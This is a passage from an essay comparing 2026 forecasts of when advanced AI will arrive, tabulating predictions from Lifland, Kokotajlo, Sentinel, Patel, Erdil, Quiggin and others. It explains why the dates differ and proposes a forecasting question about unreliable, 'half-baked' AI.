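The December dates were later because the new model allowed for shortages of electricity, data centres and chips, according to the Japanese article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) made the dates earlier again because AI was getting better at coding faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change and somewhat more confidence. Three months later the three forecasters changed their minds sharply, mostly because of METR's report on Anthropic.

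In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts and found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would take 32 months and fall in December 2027.

But dates that move four years one way and then back within about a year and a half depend on very little evidence. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's November report implied. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) then tried several other methods in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and most pointed to 2027 or 2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on data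 from Anthropic and will all be wrong if Anthropic's recent progress was a temporary burst.

METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, as thezvi points out, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Many people shortened their forecasts at once, but they were reacting to one report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world whose members know each other well. Agreement among them is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

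### The spread at the end of 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, thought earlier in 2026 that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he shortened that forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) covers other revised forecasts, including that of the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil gave much lower odds in a debate on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

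Two 2026 reports covered larger groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported the views of an outside panel, and Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* compared the expectations of the company's staff with those of the American public. At the sceptical end, the economist Quiggin (2026) wrote in *The Singularity has been postponed* that superhuman AI is 20 years away, "like fusion power", a reference to the decades-old joke that fusion is always 20 years away.

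| Who | What they forecast | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | Probably in 2027 |
| The same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* | AI that can fully automate AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
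| Patel | AI that matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Experts on the institute's panel, April and May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 |
| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | Median of 2047 |
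| Anthropic staff who responded, August | AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% expect it |
| American adults, August | The same | 39% expect it |
| Quiggin | Superhuman AI | 20 years away |

Some of these forecasts are conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A 25% chance of a slowdown that prevented the milestone would lower a 50% forecast to about 38%. The institute's panel assumed that the milestone would come this century when it gave its dates, so people who doubt that it will come at all would give later ones.

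Anthropic's survey concerns the easiest milestone in the table, which AI could reach without an intelligence explosion. The milestone is also hard to judge, because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, the field where AI has done best. Anthropic's staff know more about unreleased models than the public does, but they have chosen to work at a company that expects powerful AI.

### Why the dates differ

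Different definitions explain some of the spread. AI could replace AI researchers while it was still bad at advertising or tax law, so the milestone in the first row of the table should be reached before most of the others. But definitions can't explain the widest gap. AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably also beat 90th-percentile professionals in office jobs, yet Lifland and colleagues give the harder milestone a 35–65% chance before 2028, while the panel expects the easier one around 2047 or 2050. The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report, which probably explains part of this gap of about twenty years, but hardly all of it.

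Most of the gap probably comes from different views on how much AI will speed up its own development. Suppose two forecasters agree that full automation of office work needs 20 more years of progress at the 2026 pace. The one who expects that pace to continue would predict the milestone for the end of 2046. The other, who expects the pace to double every year after 2027, would predict it for the spring of 2031, because AI would make one year's worth of progress in 2027 and then two, four and eight years' worth in the next three years. Their forecasts would be more than 15 years apart even if they agreed completely about how good today's AI is.

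Diffusion matters most in forecasts about jobs and growth. In his keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He could accept Patel's date for AI that matches the best experts and still expect most people to have jobs in 2035. Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation may be late partly because automating everything also requires building robots and changing workplaces.

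Quiggin's comparison with fusion implies that the predicted date keeps receding. This fairly describes the panel's dates, which are still more than twenty years away. But Kurzweil has kept his date of 2029 for human-level AI, which was 24 years away when his book came out in 2005 and is now three years away. AI has also reached some intermediate goals, such as solving famous open problems, long before experts expected. We would not expect this to keep happening if human-level AI were always going to be 20 years away.

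### Forecasting half-baked AI

Quiggin has a better argument, which doesn't depend on dates. He first made it in *Singularity draft review* (2005), a review of Kurzweil's book that he posted as John Q on the blog Crooked Timber. The book had taken six weeks to ship from America, which he noted was no faster than in his great-grandfather's day, even though computing had changed enormously.

He argued that what happens to the economy depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, meaning how strongly demand responds to price. If the price halves and the elasticity is 1.5, people buy 2.8 times as much computing and total spending on it rises by 41%. If the elasticity is 0.5, they buy only 1.4 times as much and spending falls by 29%. After many halvings, computing either makes up most of the economy or becomes nearly free and stops adding much to growth. Its share stays steady only if the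 elasticity is very close to 1, and that share had been roughly steady for decades.

In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (November 2026), Quiggin described two possible outcomes for AI. In one, superintelligent agents let AI take over the economy. In the other, AI transforms a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but leaves others largely unaffected, and investors lose most of the money they put into data centres. He thought the second looked a bit more plausible, though nobody could be sure.

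This is close to a forecast of half-baked AI, but Quiggin gave no date or probability, and almost nobody else has forecast it directly. Most forecasters estimate when AI will reach some level of ability. A forecaster who says "not before 2050" could be imagining either reliable AI that improves slowly or unreliable AI that never gets fixed.

A forecaster could ask about it like this: will all of the following be true on 31 December 2035?

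1. At least half of American workers use AI in their jobs every week, according to a survey chosen in advance.
2. On a secret set of 500 freelance projects, drawn up in 2026, the best AI on sale does work as good as a professional's, without human help, on fewer than 80%.
3. That share has risen by less than five percentage points since the end of 2032.

The first condition makes sure that AI is widely used, and the second makes sure that it is still unreliable. The third separates AI that has stalled from AI that is still improving. The projects have to stay the same so that forecasters can compare scores from different years, and they have to stay secret so that companies can't train their models on them. Independent judges should mark the work without knowing whether a person or a machine did it.

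Forecasters should answer this question alongside one about an intelligence explosion, because the two probabilities need not add up to 100%. A forecaster might give a 30% chance to an explosion by 2035, 25% to lasting half-baked AI, and 45% to AI that keeps improving without an explosion. The answer to a ten-year question comes too late for anyone who has to decide now, so forecasters could also predict the score on the same projects at the end of 2028. People who expect half-baked AI to last should predict a lower score than people who expect an explosion, and the actual score would show which group was closer.
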